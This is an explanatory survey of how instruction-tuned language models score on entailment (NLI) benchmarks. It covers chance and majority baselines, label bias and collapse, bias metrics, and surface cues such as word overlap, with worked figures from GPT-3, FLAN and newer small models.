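# Near-chance entailment scores, label bias and misleading benchmark averages in instruction-tuned language models

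## Entailment tasks, how models are scored on them, and what counts as chance

In an entailment task, also called natural language inference (NLI), a model must decide whether one piece of text follows from another. People make the same kind of judgement when they check a summary against the original report. Since the mid-2000s, the task has been a standard test of how well software can work out what a text implies.

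An instruction-tuned model is a language model further trained on many tasks phrased as instructions with answers. Several of these models, mostly with fewer than about 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), do well on other work but have scored roughly at the level of blind guessing on entailment tasks. Some of them gave nearly every question the same answer. This failure is easy to miss because a model that always gives the same label gets a respectable score if that label is the most common one in the test set. Also, a benchmark (a fixed set of tests) usually has one average score over many tasks, which a single bad result barely changes.

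Calling a score "near chance" requires a figure for chance, and researchers have put that figure in different places, sometimes for the same dataset.

### Premise, hypothesis and label

The first text is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) includes a sample pair from RTE, one of the oldest entailment datasets. The premise is a news sentence reporting that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The hypothesis is that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The correct label is "not entailment" because the label depends only on what the premise supports, and the premise does not mention the accident, although Reeve did have one.

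RTE has only two labels, entailment and not entailment. Many other datasets split "not entailment" in two: contradiction, where the premise implies the hypothesis is false, and neutral, where the premise doesn't settle whether it is true. With three labels, the Reeve pair would be neutral. Given the same premise, "Dana Reeve had been married" would be an entailment and "Dana Reeve is in good health" would be a contradiction.

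Seven datasets come up repeatedly in this literature. Most have a training set, a validation (or development) set with public labels, and a test set.

- RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) merges the data of four competitions and has two labels. Its validation set has 277 pairs, drawn from news and Wikipedia.
- SNLI has three labels. Its makers gave annotators a premise and asked them to write hypotheses that stood in each of the three relations to it.
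- MNLI, or MultiNLI, follows the same recipe over several genres of text. Its "matched" test pairs come from the same genres as the training data and its "mismatched" pairs from others.
- ANLI (Adversarial NLI) has three labels and three rounds, R1 to R3. Its makers collected examples that existing models got wrong.
- CB (CommitmentBank) has three labels and only 556 pairs in all.
- QNLI has two labels. It reworks a question-answering dataset, and the system must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.
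- SciTail has two labels, entailment and neutral. The hypotheses come from school science questions and the premises from the web.

CB is small and lopsided because of how it was built. In *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2019) turned an existing collection of naturally occurring passages into an entailment dataset. Each passage contains a clause embedded under a verb such as "think", which is itself inside a question, a negation, a conditional or a phrase with a word like "might". That clause becomes the hypothesis. At least eight people had rated how committed the speaker was to the clause, from −3 (certain it is false) to +3 (certain it is true). Jiang and de Marneffe labelled a pair an entailment if at least 80% of its ratings lay between 1 and 3, a contradiction if at least 80% lay between −3 and −1, and neutral if at least 80% were exactly 0.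 They discarded the rest. Only 37 of the 556 remaining pairs are neutral. In one of them, the premise asks whether you would say that Abie was clever, and the hypothesis is that Abie was clever.

### Prompts and instruction tuning

For some years, researchers usually built entailment systems by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on thousands of labelled pairs from one dataset. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead left the model's parameters unchanged and put the task into the prompt, the text that the model continues. They tested GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller versions with 125 million to 13 billion. A zero-shot prompt contains only a task description and the question. A few-shot prompt also includes solved examples before the question, typically 10 to 100. For the SuperGLUE benchmark,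 whose eight tasks include RTE and CB, they used 32 examples.

GPT-3 was not specially trained to follow instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gave such training to LaMDA-PT, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, and named the method instruction tuning. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten differently worded templates for each, and called the resulting model FLAN.

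"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" sorts its datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and tests entailment on a version of FLAN trained without any entailment or paraphrase datasets. "Zero-shot" in FLAN's entailment results therefore means that the prompt contained no solved examples and that the instruction tuning included no entailment tasks.

### How a model's output becomes a label

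A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of its prompt. An evaluator can get a label from the model by comparing the probabilities of the allowed answers, or by letting it generate text and looking for an answer in the output.

Brown and colleagues compared probabilities wherever a task offered a choice of answers. They computed how likely the model was to continue the prompt with each option and took the likeliest as its answer. A long answer is less probable than a short one just because it has more tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), so for most datasets they compared the likelihood per token. On three question-answering datasets they used a different correction, dividing by the probability of the same words after a bare "Answer:" with no question before it:

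P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | "Answer:")

The division removes some of a model's general preference for certain words. It was used on three datasets where it raised scores on the development set, and none of the three was an entailment task.

Wei and colleagues point out another weakness in comparing probabilities. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 30% and affirmative answers a total of 50%, with 20% on "yes" and the other 30% on wordings such as "it does" and "correct". Comparing only "yes" with "no" then gives "no", although an affirmative answer is more probable overall. To address this, they ended each classification prompt with a list of the permitted answers, so that the model would concentrate its probability on those wordings.

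Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, read answers from generated text. They instructed OpenAI's ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3.5 to reply "entail" or "not entail", and both models used exactly those words on the entailment tasks. Models do not always comply, and an unrecognisable answer counts as wrong, so scores can fall far below what guessing would produce. On WiC, a two-label test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, Brown and colleagues report zero-shot scores of 0.00% at several model sizes. Always giving the same label would score about 50%, so the models' answers most likely took a form that the scoring did not accept. The smallest GPT-3 also scored 0.00% zero-shot on CB. Scores this low are a reason to check the raw answers before drawing any conclusion about entailment.

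### Three baselines

Suppose a test has k labels, and label i is the right answer for a share pᵢ of the examples. That share is the label prior. Someone who guesses without reading the text picks label i with some probability qᵢ, and the expected accuracy is

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₖpₖ

Guessing uniformly at random among k labels gives an expected accuracy of 1/k, whatever the label shares are. This uniform-guess baseline is 33.3% with three labels and 50% with two. Always picking the most common label gives the majority baseline, max(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of examples with label i. Guessing labels at random in proportion to their shares gives an expected accuracy of p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ².

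If the label shares are equal, all three figures are 1/k. Otherwise, the sum of squares lies between the other two. The general formula is a weighted average of the label shares, so its value cannot exceed the largest share. This means that no method of guessing that ignores the text has a higher expected accuracy than the majority baseline, and a model's accuracy is evidence that it used the text only if it exceeds that baseline. A score is "near chance" if, given the test's size, it cannot be distinguished from the higher of the uniform-guess and majority baselines.

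The majority-class baseline is fair even for a zero-shot model, which has never seen the test's labels and cannot know which is most common. Random guessing would be expected to score 1/k, but a model biased toward answering "contradiction", for whatever reason, will get credit for the contradictions in the test, which may make up a large share of it.

Wei and colleagues list a random-guess score of 33.3 for CB and a zero-shot accuracy of 46.4 for GPT-3, about 13 points higher. But always answering "contradiction" would score 50% on the validation set, which has 23 entailments, 28 contradictions and 5 neutral pairs according to Jiang and de Marneffe. The total of 56 matches the copy of the data distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, though Wang and colleagues give 57. The test set has 113 entailments, 121 contradictions and 16 neutral pairs.

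| Way of guessing on CB | Validation set (56 pairs) | Test set (250 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Each label equally often | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| In proportion to label shares | 42.7% | 44.3% |
| Always "entailment" | 41.1% | 45.2% |
| Always "contradiction" | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Always "neutral" | 8.9% | 6.4% |

The 42.7% is (23² + 28² + 5²) ÷ 56², or 1,338 ÷ 3,136. Wang and colleagues ran a most-frequent-label baseline on the test set and also got 48.4%, which confirms the count of 121 in 250.

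Zero-shot GPT-3's accuracy of 46.4% on the CB validation set means it got 26 of the 56 pairs right. Answering "contradiction" every time would have got 28. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that it used the text of CB at all. With so few pairs, each worth 1.8 points, even beating that baseline by two or three pairs would have been weak evidence.

GPT-3's result on CB looks slightly better by macro-F1 than by accuracy. Wang and colleagues report both measures because neutral pairs are scarce. For a single label, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the examples with that label that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the labels, so the five neutral pairs in the validation set count as much as the 28 contradictions. Always answering "contradiction"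 on that set gives an F1 of 0.667 on that label and zero on the others, for a macro-F1 of 22.2 on a scale of 100. With three labels, a model that guesses without using the text can't expect much more than 33. (Its F1 on a label is roughly the harmonic mean of the label's share of the examples and its share of the guesses. That is at most their ordinary mean, and the ordinary means add up to 1 over the three labels.) GPT-3 scored 42.8 zero-shot, so it was not simply repeating one label and may have picked up something from the text, though getting one more or one fewer neutral pair right changes macro-F1 considerably.

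Macro-F1 baselines can also be miscalculated. *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (2024) gives the majority baseline for a balanced two-label set as a macro-F1 of 0.67, based on a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. But 0.67 is the F1 for only the label that the baseline always predicts. The other label has an F1 of zero, so the macro-F1 is 0.33.

The same paper describes another way in which label shares become unequal. Its evaluation set converts three-label entailment data and multiple-choice questions into two-label questions, "support" or "not support", and most of the converted examples are labelled "not support". For example, if a three-label test has equal shares and neutral is merged with contradiction, two thirds of the examples become "not entailment". A model that always gives that answer scores 66.7%, while the uniform-guess baseline for two labels is 50%. By contrast,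 one of the paper's datasets, ECQA, has only "support" examples, so a model that always answers "support" scores 100% on it.

Papers report different chance levels even for RTE, which has two labels in nearly equal numbers. Wei and colleagues list 50.0%. Wang and colleagues found that always choosing the most common label scores 50.3% on the test set. Brown and colleagues give 56% as random performance, a figure that Wang and colleagues had used for early systems whose accuracy they described as near random. The right figure for the validation set can be calculated from results that Qin and colleagues report. ChatGPT correctly labelled 92.5% of the entailments, 78.6% of the other pairs and 85.9% of all 277 pairs. Those percentages fit a split of 146 entailments and 131 others, which makes the majority baseline 52.7%.

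The choice of baseline affects whether a model counts as better than chance. Brown and colleagues write that only their largest model did convincingly better than random on RTE in any setting. But the 13-billion-parameter version scored 62.8% zero-shot, or 174 pairs right. That is 28 more than the constant answer "entailment" would get, and more than sampling error readily explains. The case is weaker against a baseline of 56%, which may be why they did not count this result.

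### From GPT-3 to FLAN

The 2020 conclusion about GPT-3 is harder to dispute on ANLI, because its labels are close to balanced and the baselines are nearly equal. Brown and colleagues found that every version of GPT-3 below 175 billion parameters scored about 33%, even with solved examples in the prompt. The full model scored 36.8% on R1, 34.0% on R2 and 40.2% on R3 few-shot. Its R3 score was almost halfway between chance and the 48.3% achieved by the best fine-tuned system of the time. Brown and colleagues suspected a general weakness in comparing two sentences, because GPT-3 was also at chance on WiC, with 49.4% few-shot.

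Solved examples helped more on CB. Few-shot GPT-3 reached 82.1% on the validation set and 75.6% on the test set. Two much simpler systems scored on either side of the test figure. Wang and colleagues got 71.2% with a classifier that only averages word vectors, and so ignores word order, trained on CB's 250 training pairs. Jiang and de Marneffe got 81.2% with five handwritten rules, such as treating anything under a modal verb as an entailment. GPT-3's macro-F1 on the test set was 52.0, far below its accuracy. A model would get about these two scores if it handled entailments and contradictions fairly well but got hardly any neutral pairs right.

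FLAN brought clear gains a year later. The table gives zero-shot accuracies in per cent. The FLAN figures are means over the templates, with the standard deviation between templates. The last column gives the scores of the fine-tuned systems that Wei and colleagues chose for comparison.

| Dataset | GPT-3 175B (2020) | LaMDA-PT 137B (2021) | FLAN 137B (2021) | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 | 34.6 | 39.6 | 47.7 ± 1.4 | 57.4 |
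| ANLI R2 | 35.4 | 39.9 | 43.9 ± 1.3 | 48.3 |
| ANLI R3 | 34.5 | 39.3 | 47.0 ± 1.3 | 43.5 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 73.3 | 78.3 ± 7.9 | 92.5 |
| CB | 46.4 | 42.9 | 64.1 ± 14.7 | 93.6 |

LaMDA-PT is a fairer comparison than GPT-3 because it is FLAN before instruction tuning. It already outscored GPT-3 on all of these tasks except CB, so part of FLAN's lead over GPT-3 comes from the base model. Instruction tuning added 4 to 8 points on ANLI and RTE, and 21 on CB. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT prompts that others had written for GPT-3.

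FLAN remained weak on some datasets where fine-tuned models score highly. Its mean on SNLI was 43.0%, compared with 91.3% for a fine-tuned model. It scored 51.1% on matched MNLI, against 92.2%, and 59.6% on QNLI, which has two labels, against 96.9%. A simple lack of skill at entailment does not explain why FLAN beat a fine-tuned system on ANLI R3, a set built to be hard, but scored within ten points of the uniform-guess baseline on SNLI.

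Prompt wording accounts for some of it. A standard deviation of 14.7 points on CB corresponds to about eight of the 56 pairs, with only the template changing. The template that did best on development data got 47 pairs right, or 83.9%. In a separate check for overlap between the test sets and FLAN's pretraining text, Wei and colleagues used one template per dataset, and FLAN got 23 CB pairs right, or 41.1%. The validation set has 23 entailments, so FLAN would have got the same score by answering "entailment" every time, though we can't tell from the score alone whether it did. Depending on the template, a report could have put FLAN well below the majority baseline or 34 points above it. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the standard deviation on CB to 4.4 points and raised the mean to 82.6%. On SNLI, it brought the mean to 62.3%.

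Such a small, unstable test can also distort a comparison between training methods. Wei and colleagues trained and prompted a variant of FLAN with the name of the dataset in place of instructions. Averaged over ANLI's three rounds, RTE and CB, the variant scored 60.2% and standard FLAN 56.2%. They attribute this lead, which could be read as evidence against instructions, largely to CB, where the variant scored 83.9% and FLAN 64.1%. That 19.8-point gap on one of five datasets raises the average by about 4.0 points, which accounts for the whole difference.

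Later comparisons did not always report the spread in scores across templates. Qin and colleagues, testing ChatGPT in 2023, list only FLAN's best-template score on CB, 83.9%, which is level with GPT-3.5 and below ChatGPT's 89.3%. In the same comparison, T0, an instruction-tuned model of 11 billion parameters from 2021, scored 70.1%. PaLM, a Google model without instruction tuning, scored 51.8% zero-shot despite its 540 billion parameters. That is 29 pairs right, one more than the majority baseline of always answering "contradiction". Developers have since largely dropped entailment tests from the papers that announce new models, so there are fewer such results after 2023.

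Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters and tested them on task types held out of training, including entailment. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models' performance on the held-out tasks but made the three smaller ones worse. They suggest that learning some 40 training tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity and leave it less able to take on a new one.

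## Label bias: giving the same answer whatever the text says

Limited capacity is one possible reason a small instruction-tuned model does badly on entailment. Another is label bias, a tendency to give a particular label regardless of the input. In the extreme case, called collapse, the model gives nearly every input the same label.

Accuracy depends on label bias, which comes from the model and its prompt, and on the test's label prior, meaning how often each label is correct. The same bias can therefore look like failure on one test and moderate skill on another.

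### How the label prior and label bias combine

Suppose a test has N examples and a share pᵢ of them have the true label i. If the model labels a fraction rᵢ of those correctly (its per-class recall), it gets N × pᵢ × rᵢ of them right. Adding up the labels and dividing by N gives

accuracy = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₖrₖ

On a test with two labels, a model that answers "entailment" 90% of the time without reading the text gets 90% of the entailments right and 10% of the other pairs. If half the pairs are entailments, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. If 80% are entailments, it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If 20% are, it is 26%. The model behaves the same way in all three cases. Even the 74%, which may look respectable, is below the 80% it would have scored by always answering "entailment".

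We can also use the formula to work out when label bias raises accuracy. Let p be the share of the favoured label, and suppose a stronger lean toward it raises its recall by a and lowers recall on the other label by b. Accuracy then changes by pa − (1 − p)b, which is a gain if a/b is greater than (1 − p)/p. For a model that ignores the text, a and b are equal, so a stronger lean raises accuracy whenever the favoured label makes up more than half the test. If the labels have equal shares, such a model scores 50% however strongly it leans, so its accuracy doesn't show the bias.

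A model that does use the text can also gain accuracy from label bias when the test is unbalanced. For example, a model might classify 80% of entailments and 80% of non-entailments correctly, then 95% and 50% after a change of prompt. Its accuracy would fall from 80% to 72.5% on a balanced test but rise from 80% to 86% on a test with 80% entailments.

Medical researchers face the same problem with diagnostic tests. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, discuss an exercise electrocardiogram that detects coronary disease in about 60% of patients who have it and gives a negative result for about 91% of those who don't. Its accuracy is about 89% in a group where 5% have the disease and about 63% in a group where 90% do.

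One remedy is macro recall, the unweighted average of the per-class recalls. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that it equals the accuracy the model would have if every label were equally common. A model that guesses without using the text has an expected macro recall of 1/k for k labels, however biased its guesses are. The model that answers "entailment" 90% of the time therefore gets 50% on all three tests above.

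*FinNLI* (2025) introduces an entailment dataset of financial text and gives error counts for Llama 3.1 70B on two test sets, one generated with GPT-4 and the other with a Llama model. The shares and recalls below are calculated from those counts.

| | GPT-4 set: share | GPT-4 set: recall | Llama set: share | Llama set: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 46.3% | 92.3% | 32.7% | 91.4% |
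| Contradiction | 29.8% | 87.8% | 26.8% | 86.5% |
| Neutral | 23.8% | 48.2% | 40.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy | | 80.5% | | 74.9% |
| Macro recall | | 76.1% | | 77.3% |

The model's accuracy was 5.6 points lower on the second set because that set has many more neutral pairs, which this model handles worst. Its recall on each label hardly changed, and it did somewhat better on neutral pairs.

Uneven recall doesn't prove label bias in the strict sense. Llama 3.1 70B often mislabelled neutral pairs as entailments when the hypothesis went a little beyond the premise. In one case, the premise is that a company's general partner will "be economically prudent", and the hypothesis is that it will prioritise cost-effective decisions. That error depends on what the text says. Researchers can test whether a model leans toward a label regardless of the text by giving it an input with nothing in it to judge.

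### Where the bias comes from

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 a prompt for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with the string "N/A" where the review should be. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

Zhao et al. (2021) attributed part of GPT-3's bias to how common the label words are in pretraining text. On encyclopedia articles spread evenly across 14 topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it gave a label correlated with how common the label's name was (r = 0.67).

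The solved examples in the prompt also affected the model's answers. A version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters tended to repeat the most frequent label among the examples, and also the last one. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, nearly 90% of its answers were "Negative". Changing only the order of four examples could move its accuracy on a balanced test from 54.3% to 93.4%.

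Later work has qualified both explanations. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested Llama-2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 197 two-label tasks, varying the mix of labels among eight examples. The mix had little effect on bias or performance unless at least seven of the eight examples had the same label.

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, found that word frequency was a poor predictor of which label a model would collapse to. They tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on judging sentiment and safety rather than entailment. Two of the models write text from left to right, as most language models do, and three are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several passes. In 14 cases of collapse, one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, but the model collapsed to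 the more common word in only seven. The label a model favored before seeing any examples was a better predictor, matching the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases. So each model has some built-in preference among label words, but word frequency in a corpus doesn't reliably predict it.

Guo and Yuan also tested the effect of wording by keeping the same film-review examples and changing only the words that stood for positive and negative, using ten pairs of opposites. With "strong" and "weak", all five models split their answers fairly evenly. With "rich" and "poor", Llama 3 8B Instruct answered "rich" 99% of the time, while Qwen3.5 9B, a model without instruction tuning, did so 50% of the time. Both models always answered "yes" when the labels were "yes" and "no", which are common answers in entailment prompts. The prompts behind these figures had four examples of each label in alternating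 order, so an excess of one label among the examples can't explain why the models favoured one answer.

The order of the examples still mattered for some words. With "ancient" and "modern" as labels, three of the models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time when the examples alternated between labels, but all five collapsed to "modern" when the examples came in pairs with the same label. Chat training did not fix the problem. With 12 examples, LLaDA 8B, one of the diffusion models, collapsed on six of the ten pairs of opposites before chat training and seven after it.

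*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) trained models on entailment with over 30 prompt templates and 13 sets of label words, and found that the choice of label words mattered more than the meaning of the prompt. When the answers are numbered options, *RBCorr* (2026) reports a strong general bias toward option "1" on entailment datasets, and Llama 3.1 8B never chose "2". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the length of a label also affects models' answers.

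Wording can also appear to affect scores because models fail to answer in the required format. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 instruction-tuned models the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question. The models averaged 63.1% when the options had ordinary numbers and 32.6% when they had Roman numerals. But an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the right symbol, and two of the models scored 0.00% with Roman numerals. Like GPT-3's 0.00% on WiC, those two scores point to a format failure rather than a preference for one option.

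Words common in a task's subject area can also push a model toward a label. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) name this domain-label bias in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* and explain it with medical notes. Most such notes are about people who are ill, so a model may associate ordinary medical vocabulary with "sick" rather than "healthy", whatever a particular note says.

To measure the effect, they gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, strings of random words and asked it to label them "neutral" or "hate". With random English words, it favoured neither label. With words drawn at random from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. On the real tweets, with eight solved examples, GPT-J labelled most inputs as hateful and had a macro-F1 of 32.8, close to the 33.3 that a constant answer gets on a balanced two-label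 test.

Fei and colleagues covered 24 datasets, and the entailment datasets had the least domain-label bias. GPT-J still did badly on them. Its macro-F1 on CB was 24.8, barely above the 22.2 it would get by always answering "contradiction". So domain vocabulary is probably not the main reason for near-chance entailment scores, at least for this model. Label words and the examples in the prompt are more likely causes.

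### Measuring the bias

The simplest of three common measures compares the labels a model gives with the labels in the test. If sᵢ is the share of predictions that are label i, the total variation distance (TVD) is

TVD = ½ × (|s₁ − p₁| + |s₂ − p₂| + … + |sₖ − pₖ|)

This measure of label bias is the share of predictions that would have to change for the predicted label shares to match the true ones. On a balanced test, a model that always gives the same label scores 0.5 with two labels and 0.667 with three.

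Reif and Schwartz use two other measures. BiasScore works with the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. They average the probability of each label over the examples with each true label separately, then average those results, so that unequal label shares in the test don't distort the figure. If mᵢ is the resulting average for label i,

BiasScore = ½ × (|m₁ − 1/k| + |m₂ − 1/k| + … + |mₖ − 1/k|)

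The relative standard deviation of per-class accuracy (RSD) measures how unevenly the model performs across labels. Accuracy within a class is the same thing as per-class recall, so, with A as the overall accuracy,

RSD = √( ((r₁ − A)² + (r₂ − A)² + … + (rₖ − A)²) ÷ k ) ÷ A

Equal recalls give zero. Complete collapse on a balanced test gives 1 with two labels and 1.41 with three.

Suppose a test has 50 entailments and 50 other pairs, and a model gets 45 of the entailments and 15 of the others right. It answers "entailment" 80 times, so its TVD is 0.30. Its recalls are 90% and 30% and its accuracy is 60%, so its RSD is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.50. If it always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6, its average probability for "entailment" is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56, and its BiasScore is 0.06.

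The table compares this model with two others on the same test.

| Model | Accuracy | TVD | BiasScore | RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above, with 0.6 on each chosen answer | 60% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Same answers, with 1.0 on each chosen answer | 60% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Always "entailment", with 0.55 on it | 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

BiasScore is lowest for the model that has collapsed completely, because that model's probabilities are always close to even. The second model's BiasScore is five times the first's, although both models give the same answers. Greater confidence alone can therefore raise BiasScore.

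TVD can also miss bias when label shares are unequal. If 80% of the pairs are entailments and a model answers "entailment" at random 80% of the time, its TVD is zero, but its recall is 80% on entailments and 20% on the other pairs, which gives an RSD of 0.51. A model that guesses evenly on a balanced test scores zero on all three measures, so a low bias score is not evidence of skill.

### What instruction tuning changes

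Reif and Schwartz applied BiasScore and RSD to 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. Fifteen of these are entailment tasks. They tested ten models, which were Llama-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral at 7 billion, and Falcon at 7 and 40 billion, each with and without instruction tuning. They used up to 1,000 test examples per task and included between zero and 16 solved examples in the prompt.

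With two examples or none, every Llama-2 model had an average RSD of at least 0.6. The untuned ones were around 0.9, close to the RSD of a model that always gives the same label on a balanced two-label test. On most tasks, the models succeeded mainly on some labels and consistently failed on others. Eight examples helped considerably, but 16 helped little more.

Instruction tuning made performance more even across labels while often raising BiasScore. These are averages over the tasks, with eight examples in the prompt.

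| Model | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, untuned | 0.470 | 0.690 | 0.077 |
| Llama-2 7B, tuned | 0.571 | 0.417 | 0.141 |
| Llama-2 13B, untuned | 0.540 | 0.546 | 0.088 |
| Llama-2 13B, tuned | 0.592 | 0.397 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B, untuned | 0.601 | 0.432 | 0.064 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.607 | 0.389 | 0.085 |

Tuning reduced the bias of Llama-2 7B by two fifths as measured by RSD, but nearly doubled it as measured by BiasScore. Reif and Schwartz infer that the tuned models had become more confident on some labels than on others, and that a subtler bias persisted. The made-up example above suggests a milder explanation, that tuning pushed probabilities toward 0 and 1 and so magnified whatever bias remained. Either way, RSD is the better guide to which answers a user will get.

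The Llama-2 results may overstate the benefit of instruction tuning. Roughly a fifth of one collection Meta used to tune these models came from Super-NaturalInstructions, so their training data may have included some of the test tasks. Mistral also improved, but by much less.

Reif and Schwartz also checked 18 tasks whose labels have no meaning of their own, such as "A" and "B". The models were usually less biased on these than on the full set when the prompt had few or no examples, but with eight or more examples, the tuned models were often more biased on them, so neutral label names don't remove the problem. Methods that adjust the model's probabilities afterwards reduced the bias in some settings and increased it in others.

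Prompts that produced uneven recall also tended to perform poorly. For Llama-2 7B without tuning, the correlation between performance and RSD across sets of examples was −0.74, compared with −0.30 for BiasScore. Part of the correlation with RSD follows from its definition, which has accuracy in the denominator.

### Five small models on entailment in 2026

Most of the tasks in Reif and Schwartz's averages are not entailment tasks, and the models date from 2023. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five newer instruction-tuned models on MNLI, QNLI and SciTail: Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They put up to 15 solved examples in the prompt and repeated each few-shot condition with ten random draws of examples. In the prompt, they asked whether the premise entails the hypothesis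 and listed the permitted labels.

They compared the total probability of each label, not its probability per token, which put labels with more tokens at a disadvantage. This scoring could explain some of the bias they found, for instance on QNLI, where one label is "not entailment".

On MNLI, which is balanced, the models ranged from poor to fairly good. F1 here is macro-F1.

| Model | Zero-shot F1 | Best F1 | Accuracy at best F1 | Examples at best F1 |
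|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5 | 45.4 | 50.4% | 1 (entailment) |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 50.8 | 80.6 | 80.7% | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.7 | 71.8 | 72.2% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 68.6 | 68.9% | 1 (entailment) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.9% | 15 |

The row for Phi-4-mini omits the results between zero and 15 examples. When Dikaios and colleagues added one example to the prompt, the model's predictions collapsed to a single label. Their appendix compares its errors without examples to its errors after one entailment example. The collapse persisted with up to five examples, and with eight the results varied widely from one draw of examples to another. With 15, the model reached 80.7%, level with Gemma 2, which has more than twice as many parameters.

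A complete collapse on MNLI means an accuracy of 33.3% and a macro-F1 of 16.7. Testing Phi-4-mini only with one to five examples would have put it at chance on a task where it can get four pairs in five right. Phi-4-mini did not collapse with few examples on QNLI, where its best accuracy was 82.0%.

When models were given a single example, its label affected the results for most of them. An entailment example gave the best one-example result in 11 of the 15 model-dataset combinations. Mistral was the exception, showing no significant difference between labels on any dataset. Dikaios and colleagues suggest that an entailment example may carry more information for telling the labels apart, but they say the reason isn't clear.

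Their TVD figures show how far one example can skew the answers. For Llama 3.2 3B on MNLI, the distance was 0.260 with no examples, 0.278 after an entailment example, 0.320 after a contradiction example and 0.607 after a neutral one. With three equally common labels, a distance above 0.333 is possible only if exactly one label is over-represented. After the neutral example, one label must therefore have made up 0.333 + 0.607, or 94%, of all answers. Accuracy can't have been above about 39% in that case, even if all the other answers were correct.

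Examples did not always make the bias worse. On SciTail, adding an example labeled entailment cut Phi-4-mini's distance from 0.361 to 0.183. For Gemma 2 on MNLI, the distance was 0.014 with no examples and rose after an example of any label, but never above 0.122.

On SciTail, two measures of performance also moved in opposite directions. Dikaios and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) alongside macro-F1. With two labels, MCC is the correlation between the predicted and true labels when each is coded as 0 or 1. Guessing without the text gives an expected value of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. As they added examples to the prompt, the macro-F1 of Llama 3.2 3B rose gradually, but its MCC dropped with one example, whichever label it had.

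Macro-F1 can rise like this because, as Opitz points out, it partly rewards a model for giving each label as often as it occurs. In SciTail, 63.3% of the pairs are neutral and the rest are entailments. Always answering "entails" gives a macro-F1 of about 27, while answering "entails" at random 36.7% of the time gives about 50. The expected correlation with the truth is zero in both cases. Llama 3.2 3B scored 32.2 with no examples, which would fit a model that answers "entails" more than 90% of the time. A shift toward the true label shares could have raised that score considerably, even if the model read the text no better.

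Its best macro-F1 on SciTail, 56.6 with 15 examples, is higher than expected from blind guessing. The MCC in that setting was 0.209, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.047, so the model was using the text to some extent. Yet its accuracy was 61.4%, about two points below the score for answering "neutral" every time.

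## Surface cues: answering from part of the text

A model with label bias tends to give the same answer whatever it reads. Other models' answers vary with the text, but only because the models respond to a surface cue, a feature of the text that correlates with a label but doesn't determine whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

One such cue is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, illustrate it with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The correct label is entailment, and a model could get it right just because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Swapping the two nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but no longer entails the hypothesis. A model that relies on overlap still answers "entailment".

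A model can use cues like this in the text to beat the majority baseline without working out how the premise and hypothesis relate, so a good score doesn't prove that it has identified that relation.

### Classifiers that get only the hypothesis

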